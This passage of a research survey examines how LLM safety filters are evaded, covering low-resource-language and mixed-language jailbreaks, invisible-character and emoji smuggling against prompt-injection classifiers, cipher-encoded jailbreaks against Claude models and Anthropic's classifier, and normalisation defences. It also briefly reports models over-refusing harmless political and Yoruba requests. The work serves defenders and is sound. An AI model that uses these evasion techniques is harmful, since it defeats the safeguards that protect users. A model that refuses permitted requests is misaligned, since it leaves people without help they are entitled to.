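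The filters on these products seem to detect political risk largely from the words of the prompt, by looking for known names, symbols and the relation between them. The systems also check finished pictures. A picture of a leader with a banned symbol looks the same whatever language the request was in, so an image filter that recognised such scenes would have stopped the English and mixed versions equally. Because so many pictures came through, the image check seems to have done little to block political content, although Help Net Security describes it as effective against sexual and violent pictures.

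The researchers tried two fixes. Translating each prompt into the language most closely tied to its subject cut the jailbreaks' success rate to between 14% and 18%. A strict standing instruction stopped every attempt, but in some cases it also made the model reject every harmless political request in the test.

Bell and colleagues (2025), as described by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that translating text into English and then classifying it beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The result depends on the translator, though, which can make insults or slang milder. Filters that read the local language directly avoid translation. SEALGuard, trained on local and translated prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages, improved on Llama Guard's rate of blocking attacks by 48%. LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore and its mixture of English with other languages, got worse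 when its developers added carelessly translated training data.

### Whether the harm registers inside the model

A filter can also read the protected model's internal activations. It then needs no text classifier of its own, but it depends on those activations indicating that a request is harmful. Two papers from the summer of 2026 examine whether they do so for requests in low-resource languages.

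Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers took activations from one middle layer for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and averaged each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, which points from harmless towards harmful:

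v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt x, s(x) = h(x) · v, measures how far the prompt's activation h(x) lies along the direction v. To check that this direction affects behaviour, the researchers removed it from the activations. Refusal rates for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages fell almost to zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

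They then scored prompts in languages not used to find the direction. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. However, the harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages. Suppose that in English harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, so a developer blocks anything above 5. If harmful Swahili prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about 1, the filter misses every harmful one, even though any threshold between 1 and 4 would separate the two groups.

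One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to improve the threshold after such a shift. A fuller version used a small classifier, with 32 examples of each kind, to decide when to strengthen the direction. Refusals of harmful requests in six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Without any examples in the target language, the method helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

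The paper's title somewhat overstates these results. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered after the repair, the classifier had judged 94% harmless. But it had correctly flagged 68% of the prompts that Qwen went on to answer.

That second kind of failure matters less to a filter, which can stop the reply whether or not the model would refuse. After the repair, Qwen refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts in the six languages. Together with a filter that blocked everything the classifier flagged, those refusals would have stopped about 88%, calculated from the published figures. The filter would also have blocked more harmless prompts. Refusal of harmless prompts is already a serious problem in Yoruba, where Qwen refused 39.8% of them before the repair and 48.6% after it.

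### Where the signal may be missing

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reach a less hopeful conclusion about the rarest languages. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, then translated every pair from English into 17 other languages. They also made versions that mix languages, versions written in another alphabet, and versions translated repeatedly. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

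For each language and layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful activations from harmless ones. They also extracted a refusal direction from English prompts that a model had refused or answered. They could then test separately whether the harm was detectable and whether the activation went far enough in the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

Probes detected harm well in the better-resourced languages and in a middle group that includes Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, with at least an 85% chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Yet the models often answered harmful requests in the middle group. Much like Aziz and colleagues, Ifebi and colleagues explain this as a signal that is present but too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the later layers, where the signal seemed to be gone and no choice of threshold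 could recover it.

The papers report different results for Yoruba, which Aziz and colleagues could still decode. But they read middle layers, and *Minionese* shows the collapse in late ones. The prompts also differ. The earlier paper uses unequal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so they can't be matched pairs, and its scores may reflect differences of topic or style. Matched pairs are a harder test and closer to what a filter has to do when a harmless question resembles a harmful one.

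Ifebi and colleagues also compared the parts of the activations that represent harm in each language with those in English, and found them almost at right angles for the rarest languages. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a filter using the English direction would detect very little in those languages. An activation consists of thousands of numbers, and with only 770 prompts per language, many different probes fit the data about equally well. Separately fitted probes can therefore point in different directions even when one probe would work for both languages. Aziz and colleagues tested the transfer directly by applying one direction to new languages, and it mostly worked.

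The high success rates in *Minionese* also need careful interpretation. Ifebi and colleagues translated non-English replies into English, because WildGuard is unreliable in other languages, and counted every reply that WildGuard didn't label a refusal as a success. By that measure, the success rate against Llama was 100% for Yoruba requests, but a reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless, and Llama wrote African languages very badly in the *AfriGuard* tests.

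The two papers suggest that developers who want to filter on activations check each language before choosing a fix. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separate at some layer, a handful of labelled examples can set the threshold. If they don't, the developer needs another method, such as translating the prompt and running a text classifier on it, or using a model that handles the language better.

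Separate thresholds for each language are hard to apply to prompts that mix languages, such as Yoruba and English. Aziz and colleagues found that, for Gemma, examples from one low-resource language helped in others almost as much as examples from the target language did. They helped much less for Llama, so a shared threshold would suit some models and not others. The study tested only plain requests. A jailbreak wrapped around a request could change the score by itself, so a threshold that works for a plain Swahili question may fail when the same question appears inside a persuasive Swahili story.

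## Six filters tested against altered characters

Translation changes a prompt's words, while the look-alike letters and invisible characters that got "umbrella" past the toy filter change only how the words are spelled. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six working filters against this second kind of change. Four of the five authors work at Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, so they had a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

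These six filters try to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are texts meant to override the instructions a model already has, such as a line hidden in a web page that the model is reading. They look for the form of an attack, whereas most of the filters in the language tests judge whether a text is about something harmful. Azure Prompt Shield, a Microsoft cloud service, returned only a verdict, while the other five also gave the researchers a score. Two filters from Protect AI, Meta's Prompt Guard and a filter from Vijil are small neural networks. Nvidia's NeMo Guard detector runs a numerical summary of the prompt through a set of decision trees.

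The researchers took 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks from existing collections and used a program to apply twelve alterations to each. Some alterations replace letters with look-alikes, digits or full-width letters (the wide Latin characters used in East Asian typesetting). Others add accents, underlining or invisible characters. Emoji smuggling hides the whole prompt in invisible characters attached to an emoji, so a person sees only the emoji. An alteration succeeded if the filter labelled the altered prompt benign. The researchers call the resulting evasion rate an attack success rate.

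| Average evasion rate | Injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield, all twelve alterations | 71.98% | 60.15% |
| Protect AI v2, all twelve alterations | 20.26% | not tested |
| Emoji smuggling, all filters | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted characters, all filters | 26.82% | 7.95% |

The last alteration adds stray characters, along with control codes that make a screen erase them. It was far less effective than emoji smuggling, which got every prompt past every filter.

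### How much the alterations added

Filters also miss some unaltered prompts. Azure missed about 41% of the original injections and Protect AI v2 about 16%. The paper doesn't state whether those prompts stayed in the count, but the reported rates suggest they did. The 7.95% rate is 31 out of 390, which is the number of attempts if all 78 jailbreaks went to five filters (Protect AI v2 isn't trained on jailbreaks). Likewise, 26.82% is 766 out of 2,856, which is the number of attempts if 476 injections went to six filters.

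The alterations may have raised Azure's average miss rate on injections from 41% to 72%. Deleting characters may not have caused any additional misses, since Azure and Protect AI v2 already missed more than a quarter of the unaltered injections on average.

Emoji smuggling alone accounts for 8.3 points of Protect AI v2's low average evasion rate of 20.26%. The other eleven alterations average about 13%, which is less than the 16% it missed in plain text, so some of them probably made the filter more likely to raise an alarm. The researchers didn't report false positives, so a filter that blocks anything odd would do well in this test. In *MUZZLE* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that browse the web, Protect AI v2 wrongly flagged more than 98% of harmless browser content. That setting is very different from a chat prompt, but the result is a reason not to pick this filter on its evasion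 rate alone.

### What the filter receives

Rule-based tools fail on altered characters in the same way as the toy filter. In *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), researchers inserted invisible characters into pieces of private information that a rule-based detector had caught, and the detector then missed 99.7% of those pieces.

Trained filters can often still recognise an attack from the fragments of text that look-alikes and accents leave intact. Text hidden entirely in invisible characters gives them almost no usable input. The filter's tokeniser may have no entries for those characters, in which case it drops them or replaces them with a marker for "unknown", and the filter classifies only an emoji. Large chat models usually break an unfamiliar character into its bytes, so the hidden text at least reaches them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends that operators test whether the filter's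 tokeniser and the model's treat such characters the same way.

Hackett and colleagues also tried eight existing programs that misspell or replace the words a filter relies on most. Those words are easiest to find when the filter gives a score. Azure's doesn't, so the researchers ranked the words with an open filter and used the ranking to choose which ones to change in prompts for Azure. This raised the evasion rate. Keeping a filter's scores secret therefore protects it less if attackers can download a similar one.

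### Whether the model understands and answers

A benign label means only that the prompt reaches the model, which was GPT-4o mini in this study. Mindgard's summary of the work, *Bypassing LLM guardrails* (2025), claims that the model can still understand altered prompts, but the researchers wrote in the paper that this needs more rigorous testing.

Later results suggest that models often don't act on hidden text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether models follow instructions written in invisible characters. With access to tools, which can help a model decode the characters, GPT-4o mini followed the instructions 0.9% of the time, GPT-5.2 10.3% and Anthropic's Sonnet 47.4%. The highest rates, from 69% to 100%, came only when the prompt also explained how to decode the text. The hiding schemes may differ somewhat from emoji smuggling. Still, a prompt that gets past all six filters is of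 little use to an attacker if the model behind them can't decode the hidden text, and a filter could detect a visible explanation of how to decode it.

Visible alterations can also make a model refuse more often. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues wrote harmful requests in look-alike letters, and a Mistral model's refusal rate rose from 38% in plain text to 91%.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured both whether injections evaded the filters and whether they still worked on the model, but it reworded the injections and left their characters unchanged. Rewording raised the share that Protect AI v2 missed from 64.8% to 86.8%, and the share that Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2 missed from 59.3% to 98.9%. But only 16.5% of the attacks on Protect AI v2 and 15.4% of those on Prompt Guard 2 were confidently classified as harmless and still worked on the model. Before rewording,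 Protect AI v2 already missed 64.8% of these injections, compared with about 16% of the ones that Hackett and colleagues used, so the choice of attacks matters as much as the alteration.

### Tests since April 2025

No one appears to have rerun the twelve alterations on the same six filters. One of the six now has a successor, Prompt Guard 2. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the company changed the tokeniser to resist attacks that fragment words or insert spaces. On a private set of English jailbreaks, with the threshold set to block 1% of harmless prompts, the new version caught 97.5% and the old one 21.2%. Meta gives no results there for altered characters, so the new tokeniser's effect on them is unknown.

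The closest thing to a retest is *Unread or Unenforced*, in which Zhang and colleagues altered 100 harmful prompts and recorded how many each of two larger filters that judge content blocked. The plain-text row is calculated from their published rates.

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
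| Added accents and similar marks | 79 | 25 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Whole text in invisible "tag" characters | 0 | 0 |

Llama Guard 3 handled every alteration that left the text visible. Some of this was over-blocking, since it blocked 39 of 100 harmless prompts in look-alike letters, compared with 23 in plain text. WildGuard blocked fewer harmless prompts in look-alike letters (23) than in plain text (45). Both filters missed everything in the last row, and all six filters missed emoji smuggling. The results for full-width letters show that a buyer can learn little about one filter from another's score.

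### Cleaning the text before the filter reads it

An operator can undo most of these alterations before the prompt reaches the filter. The table shows the usual steps applied to the umbrella filter, with an example of harmless text that each step can damage.

| Variant | Step that helps | Harmless text at risk |
|---|---|---|
| ｕｍｂｒｅｌｌａ (full-width) | Unicode normalisation | "x²" becomes "x2" |
| umbrеllа (Cyrillic е and а) | a table of look-alikes | Russian "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
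| úmbrélla | removing accents | Spanish "papá" (dad) becomes "papa" (potato) |
| u·m·b·r·e·l·l·a | deleting invisible characters | Persian verbs, family emoji |
| `&#117;&#109;&#98;`… | decoding HTML entities | a question about how to write entities |
| `dW1icmVsbGE=` | decoding Base64 | ordinary words that are valid Base64 |
| paraguas, mwavuli | translation only | slang and insults, which can come out milder |

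Unicode normalisation replaces characters that the standard lists as variants with their basic forms. NFKC, the strongest common kind, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones. It does not change the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a". Replacing look-alikes therefore requires a separate table.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, combines several of these steps. It uses a table to replace look-alike Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and decorative letters, standardises quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible format characters and collapses spaces. Its developers found that this cleaning helped when the detector was in use but hurt when applied to the training data, because the detector then had no altered text to learn from.

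In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), which tested attacks planted in web pages, normalisation added less than 0.5% to the processing time. It left look-alike characters inside blocks of program code unchanged.

#### Invisible characters that people need

Deleting invisible characters restores the fourth variant, but some of those characters have ordinary uses. Persian spelling puts one between the two parts of many verbs, such as *mi-khāham* ("I want"), to stop the letters from joining. Without it the word is still readable, but its spelling is different and may not be the one a filter learned. A related character joins emoji. The family emoji is several people joined in a row, and the rainbow flag is a white flag joined to a rainbow, so deleting the joiners splits both into separate emoji.

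*enclawed* (2026), a security layer for AI assistants, deletes a range of characters that includes both of these. *Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends targeting the specific patterns that hiding schemes use, because deleting broad categories also breaks emoji.

Even the tag characters that got past both filters have a legitimate use. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that they began as invisible markers for a text's language and now modify special character sequences. The flag of Scotland, for example, is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a code for the country. A filter that deletes all tag characters turns the Scottish flag into a plain black one. An operator could keep the few sequences that stand for real flags and delete the rest.

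A step that removes only format characters leaves in place any text smuggled in the characters that adjust an emoji's appearance, because Unicode classes those as marks. Normalisation doesn't remove tag characters, according to *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* on the security blog trackr.live. One pass of deletion may also not be enough. If a program deletes "umbrella" once from "umbumbrellarella", the remaining letters form "umbrella" again.

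Removing accents does the most damage outside English. Arabic marks short vowels with small signs above and below the letters, and without them *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kutub* ("books") are spelled the same. Everyday Arabic usually omits the signs, so removing them mostly affects texts whose writers added them for clarity, such as schoolbooks.

#### Decoding, and knowing when to stop

Base64 decoding turns `dW1icmVsbGE=` back into "umbrella", which the toy filter blocks. An attacker can encode that string again, which gives `ZFcxaWNtVnNiR0U9`. One round of decoding then produces only the first string, so the filter needs a second round.

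A decoder that keeps going until nothing more decodes can end up decoding the banned word itself. For example, "umbrella" is valid Base64 because it has eight letters, all in the Base64 alphabet, and decoding it gives six bytes that aren't readable text. The decoder therefore has to check for banned words at every stage and reject results that make no sense.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) proposed decoding text repeatedly in this way, and scanning it again at each level, for a scanner that protects AI shopping agents from misleading product descriptions. They haven't tested this on nested encodings. Without a decoding step, their scanner missed Base64 and the percent codes used in web addresses.

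The only published evidence found on HTML entities comes from Louck and colleagues, who list them among the disguises their scanner catches without a separate decoding step but give no detection rate or sample size. No test was found that isolates entities against a widely used filter, and the ready-made PyRIT tests also leave them out. Defenders can easily undo this disguise, because every entity stands for exactly one character or a short fixed sequence, and standard web software already contains the decoder. The program should decode entities before it applies the look-alike table or deletes anything, because an entity can stand for a Cyrillic letter or an invisible character.

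Decoding a cipher requires guessing which method was used. *DecipherGuard* (2025) adds a decoding stage in front of a filter to handle Base64, Zulu and the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places. For the Caesar cipher, it tries every possible shift and keeps the result that looks most like English. A Swahili sentence under the same cipher would probably stay scrambled, since no shift produces English.

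A filter can also miss a word that has been decoded correctly. `bXdhdnVsaQ==` decodes to the Swahili word "mwavuli", which isn't on the toy filter's list. The operator then needs translation or a filter that works in Swahili, and the language tests found weaknesses in both.

#### Which version the model receives

The damage to Persian text and emoji depends partly on whether the model receives the cleaned text. If the operator cleans a copy for the filter and sends the original to the model, users lose nothing, but the model still receives any hidden text. If the model gets the cleaned text too, hidden instructions never reach it, but a pupil's question about Arabic vowel signs may arrive without the signs.

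*Unvalidated Trust* suggests checking both the raw and the cleaned text, raising an alert when they differ in suspicious ways, and logging what the cleaning removed. This protects against cleaning that destroys evidence, as Base64 decoding would if it replaced "umbrella" with six unreadable bytes. However, checking more versions also increases the risk of false positives. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, checking six versions of each message could raise the false positive rate to as much as 6%. Some harmless messages are more likely than average to be flagged. Louck and colleagues' scanner wrongly flagged six of 50 harmless texts that they had chosen to be difficult, including two policy texts in Hebrew.

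Cleaning the prompt doesn't help a filter read an encoded reply. AWS points out in *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that an attacker can also ask a model to answer in Base64 or Morse code. A request for a Base64 answer about umbrellas can avoid the word by describing "the thing people hold over their heads in the rain". The output filter then needs the same decoders as the input filter.

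## Encoded jailbreaks against Claude models and their filters

Models can read far more encodings now than in 2023, which makes encoded prompts more useful to an attacker. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 34% of their Base64 requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The attack worked best when both the request and the reply were encoded. GPT-4's rate fell to 9% when only the request was in Base64, and to 6% when only the reply was. Adding two instructions about how to word the reply raised the rates to 56% for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude. On Claude, one of those instructions had never worked alone and the other had worked 16% of the time.

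Later that year, Yong and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests in Base64 to the June version of GPT-4. It refused 518 and answered only one (0.19%), so the attack didn't fail because the encoding confused the model. But the test included no harmless requests in Base64, so it can't show whether GPT-4 recognised the harm or had learned to refuse the encoding.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, explained ciphers to the same version of GPT-4. The most effective English cipher got unsafe replies from it 72.1% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ciphers they invented by shuffling the alphabet didn't work, even with more than ten examples. GPT-4's resistance to Base64 evidently didn't extend to every other encoding, although the two tests used different requests and the cipher test also showed the model sample unsafe exchanges.

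### What a jailbreak costs the answer

Someone who gets an answer out of a model may still get a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of quality its name. Harmful instructions are hard to grade, so they used harmless questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology, and made models refuse them, much like the toy model that must never discuss umbrellas. They did this by instructing a model to refuse the topic, by training it to, or by rewording maths problems so that they involved bombs or drugs. Then they jailbroke the model and compared its accuracy with that of the original:

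jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 umbrella questions right. Under a jailbreak, it refuses 20 and gets 60 of the other 80 right, which is 75%. The tax is (80 − 75) ÷ 80, or about 6%.

The researchers tried eight jailbreaks and measured the "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and a jailbreak's success rate didn't predict it. One jailbreak, which translated the questions, reduced a Llama model's accuracy on the hardest maths problems by more than 40%. Larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, so the researchers concluded that a more capable model doesn't lower the tax.

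### Twenty-eight jailbreaks, five Claude models

A year later, four researchers at Anthropic came to the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Outsiders had submitted 15 of the 28 to Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. Another five came from red-teaming organisations, and eight from research papers and a public post.

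Each jailbreak is a template, plus an encoding if it uses a cipher, that code can apply to any question without a model rewriting anything. Applying one person's idea to thousands of questions therefore takes very little compute, as with PyRIT's rule-based converters.

The questions were harmless, multiple-choice and drawn from five existing sets, which covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), biosecurity knowledge (WMDP), virology, laboratory protocols and planning DNA cloning. A program added one of ten prompting strategies to each question, such as asking the model to reason at length or to criticise its own answer. It then encoded the result and put it into the template. In half of the strategies, a second message in plain text listed the answer choices and asked for a letter.

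The researchers kept the best of the ten scores for each jailbreak on each set of questions, because a determined attacker would look for the best approach. No strategy was best more than about a fifth of the time. The strongest models most often did best when the prompt told them to decode everything before answering, while the weakest, Haiku 4.5, most often did so when it had to answer straight away.

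Their measure of the loss is relative degradation:

relative degradation = 1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ best accuracy without it)

Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The umbrella model above got 60 of 100 questions right under the jailbreak and 80 without it. Its relative degradation is therefore 1 − 60 ÷ 80, or 25%, although its jailbreak tax by the 2025 formula was 6%.

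The table shows results for the science questions, the cloning questions and all five sets together. The losses are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Science, plain | Science, jailbroken | Loss on science | Loss on cloning | Average loss, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 31% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% | 30% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% | 27% | 18.6% |
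| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% | 17% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% | 25% | 7.7% |

Zhu and colleagues lead with the first and last rows, 33.1% and 7.7%. Those rows differ in both model and thinking setting, because only Opus 4.6 was also run with maximum thinking, which has the model reason at length before it answers. Without maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost 11.4%, almost the same as Opus 4.5. The trend across models is still clear, but some of the gap between 33.1% and 7.7% comes from the setting.

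Most of the 7.7% comes from the cloning questions. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost an average of 3.5% on the other four sets and nothing on the laboratory protocols. The cloning set also appears to have only 33 questions, since its plain scores are all multiples of one thirty-third. At that size, a single question moves the score by three points.

The cloning result also shows that relative degradation can be a misleading measure of danger. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's jailbroken score on those questions from 62.7% to 73.2%, which would help an attacker. But it raised the score without jailbreaks more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the relative loss grew from 17% to 25%. The jailbroken score itself is a better measure of how much help an attacker gets. Averaged across jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

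#### What multiple-choice questions can't measure

A model that can't read the biosecurity questions can still score 25% by guessing, because each question has four choices. Haiku 4.5's score on them fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a loss of 33%. Counting only the points above 25%, its score fell from 57.2 to 30.1, a loss of 47%. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%. Guessing therefore hides some of the damage, mainly in the weaker model, and the gap between weak and strong models is probably wider than in the published figures.

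Answering a multiple-choice question is also easier than real misuse, which would need long, correct answers, often in a cipher, and would usually take several steps. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions in place of harmful ones and assumed that the losses carry over.

The researchers ran a small test of longer work, giving an agent 30 open-ended biology tasks that it could divide among helper agents. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to help without refusing. When they gave it only an encoded instruction, it decoded the instruction and did the rest of the task in plain text, which a filter could have read. So they pressed it to keep working in the cipher.

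Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, the model's score fell by an average of 40%, compared with 8 to 15% on the multiple-choice sets. With Morse code, it fell by 60.7%. Under the ciphers, only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns remained encoded. These results fit an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues (2025), which Zhu and colleagues cite, that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

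On long tasks, an attacker thus has to either work openly or do the task badly. Zhu and colleagues call this result preliminary because they tried only one way of adapting the jailbreaks, and a patient attacker might find a better one.

### Stronger models can read more variants

How well the models decode the ciphers explains much of the difference between them. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from the science questions for three of the models and found that how well a model decoded a cipher correlated strongly with how accurately it answered (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read at least four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Part of the correlation may reflect general ability, since a stronger model would both decode better and know more of the answers.

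Length matters too. An encoding can make a text much longer, and the model has to work through all of it. The eight letters of "umbrella" take up 30 characters in Morse code:

`..- -- -... .-. . .-.. .-.. .-`

Jailbreaks that added more tokens generally reduced performance more. The rank correlation was 0.69 over all five question sets and 0.85 on the science questions. It was weakest on the cloning questions, at 0.41, but those are already long, and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost far more performance on the cloning questions than on any other set, so very long encoded texts may be the main obstacle left for it at that setting. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the need for reasoning also increases the loss. They found some support for this but treat it as suggestive, because they had only five question sets, which also differ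 in length and subject.

The results probably differ from the 2025 study's because the jailbreaks were of different kinds. None of the eight that Nikolić and colleagues tested used a cipher. The one that reduced performance most used another model to rewrite the prompt, which can damage a question before the target model sees it. If the rewrite drops a number from a maths problem, even a very capable model can't recover it. A cipher loses nothing if the model decodes it correctly. The studies also compared different ranges of models, since the Llama models were three sizes from one generation and the Claude models were successive releases as well as different sizes.

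The number of usable variants for hybrid red-teaming therefore grows as models improve. In 2023, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to prompts in the ROT13 cipher 62% of the time, and Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow it. Three years later, in Anthropic's test of longer tasks, ROT13 lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 1.7%. A tester who dropped ROT13 in 2023 because the replies made no sense would have to put it back. In the earlier example of 20 seeds in 31 languages, each extra encoding that a model learns to read adds as many as 620 prompts it can understand.

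Zhu and colleagues list three ciphers that still sharply lower every model's performance, while Base64, Morse code and swapping letters for digits barely lower the stronger models' scores on the multiple-choice sets. The range of ciphers that models can handle may be growing quickly, though. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn an arbitrary cipher from the prompt alone, and that their refusals weaken or disappear when they use it.

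A model that can read a variant won't necessarily answer it. A stronger model may also recognise the harm more often, which tests with harmless questions can't measure. Anthropic's results show what an attacker could get from a model once its refusals and filters had failed. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not rely on jailbroken answers being poor when they argue that a model is safe to release.

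### What Anthropic's filter let through

The filter also has to decode these encodings. Zhu and colleagues tested each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology prompts on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the three models in their study that Anthropic protects with its filters. They then ran the latest version of Anthropic's exchange classifier on each exchange.

Most of the jailbreaks almost never evaded the filter, including many that badly degraded the answers. One complex cipher, which hides letters in sequences of numbers, evaded the filter 52 to 92% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An elaborate cover story with no cipher, from a red-teaming organisation, evaded the filter 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10 to 14%. An automated search, which kept adjusting a piece of text until it got past the filter, did better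 than any of these, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The cipher can still do harm even though the model loses a third of its accuracy. A model that answers 80 of 100 plain questions correctly would still answer about 53 correctly in the cipher. A filter that lets through 52 to 92% of the exchanges would then pass between 28 and 49 correct answers, assuming it blocks right and wrong ones equally often. An attacker could also ask the same question several times and compare the replies.

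The evasion rates may overstate how often the cipher got harmful help. The same 25 prompts went to the same filter each time, so the spread from 52% to 92% probably comes mostly from differences in the models' replies. If a model misreads a cipher and writes something harmless, the filter may have nothing to block, and the exchange counts as an evasion. This could happen often with a cipher that even the best models struggle with. The concern applies less to the automated search, because the models answered almost as well with it as without it.

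The 52% result is 13 of 25 prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The results near zero are also uncertain. A jailbreak that gets through 5% of the time would fail on all 25 prompts more than a quarter of the time, so a test of this size can't rule out a 5% evasion rate, which would be very useful to an attacker who can send many variants.

The low rates could also be the result of training the filter on these jailbreaks or similar attacks, since most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's own bounty programme or from testers attacking its safeguards. A near-zero rate would then show only that the filter recognises these particular templates, not that it recognises encodings in general. Finding out whether it does would require testing it on ciphers that Anthropic hadn't seen.

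Anthropic was also testing its own models and filter. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures, and it published a result that reflects badly on the filter. But it chose the prompts and jailbreaks itself, and it withheld the full templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that teams from the two governments' AI institutes got past earlier versions of the company's filters with ciphers and character substitutions. One jailbreak hid whole harmful conversations in an encoding, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. UK AISI says such work is meant to help developers strengthen their systems.

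Anthropic also wrote that its improved systems could detect disguised harmful content "regardless of encoding method". The May 2026 results only partly support this, because the filter stopped most of the encodings tested, including Base64 and Morse code, but missed at least half of the exchanges in the hardest cipher on every model.

The study covers only one company's models. Zhu and colleagues expect the same trends in other companies' models but did not test them. Other companies' safeguards may have similar gaps. Townsend (2026), in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, reported on 21 August that researchers had used encryption to hide malicious instructions from the safeguards on xAI's and Google's models.

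## Training filters on machine-made variants

Machine-made variants help testers find gaps and give developers labelled examples for training filters to close them. This may be how Anthropic's filter learned to stop so many ciphers. Developers can generate the variants from a jailbreak that somebody has already used or from written rules about what a model may discuss.

### From one jailbreak to a thousand

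In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had broken even strong fixed defences within hours of their release. They proposed that developers watch for jailbreaks that work and then quickly train a filter to block the whole class. The training examples come from jailbreak proliferation, in which a model generates many variants of an observed jailbreak.

Suppose a model must never discuss umbrellas, and someone gets around this by asking for a bedtime story in which a grandmother teaches a child to fold one. The developer gives a second model that prompt and another forbidden request, such as how to mend an umbrella, and asks it to write a similar jailbreak for the new request. The second model might write a prompt asking for a story about a sailor who explains his repairs to the crew. After a thousand rounds, the developer has a thousand prompts that use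 the same trick but share few words. Proliferation applies a trick to new requests, whereas PyRIT's converters change only the form of an existing request.

In the study, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated the variants. It summarised how an observed jailbreak worked, then wrote a new one for a different harmful request. The researchers wrote the opening of its answer so that it wouldn't refuse. They made 1,000 attempts for each of six kinds of jailbreak and used the results to protect GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2 filtered only the prompts to each model, because filtering a prompt doesn't delay the reply.

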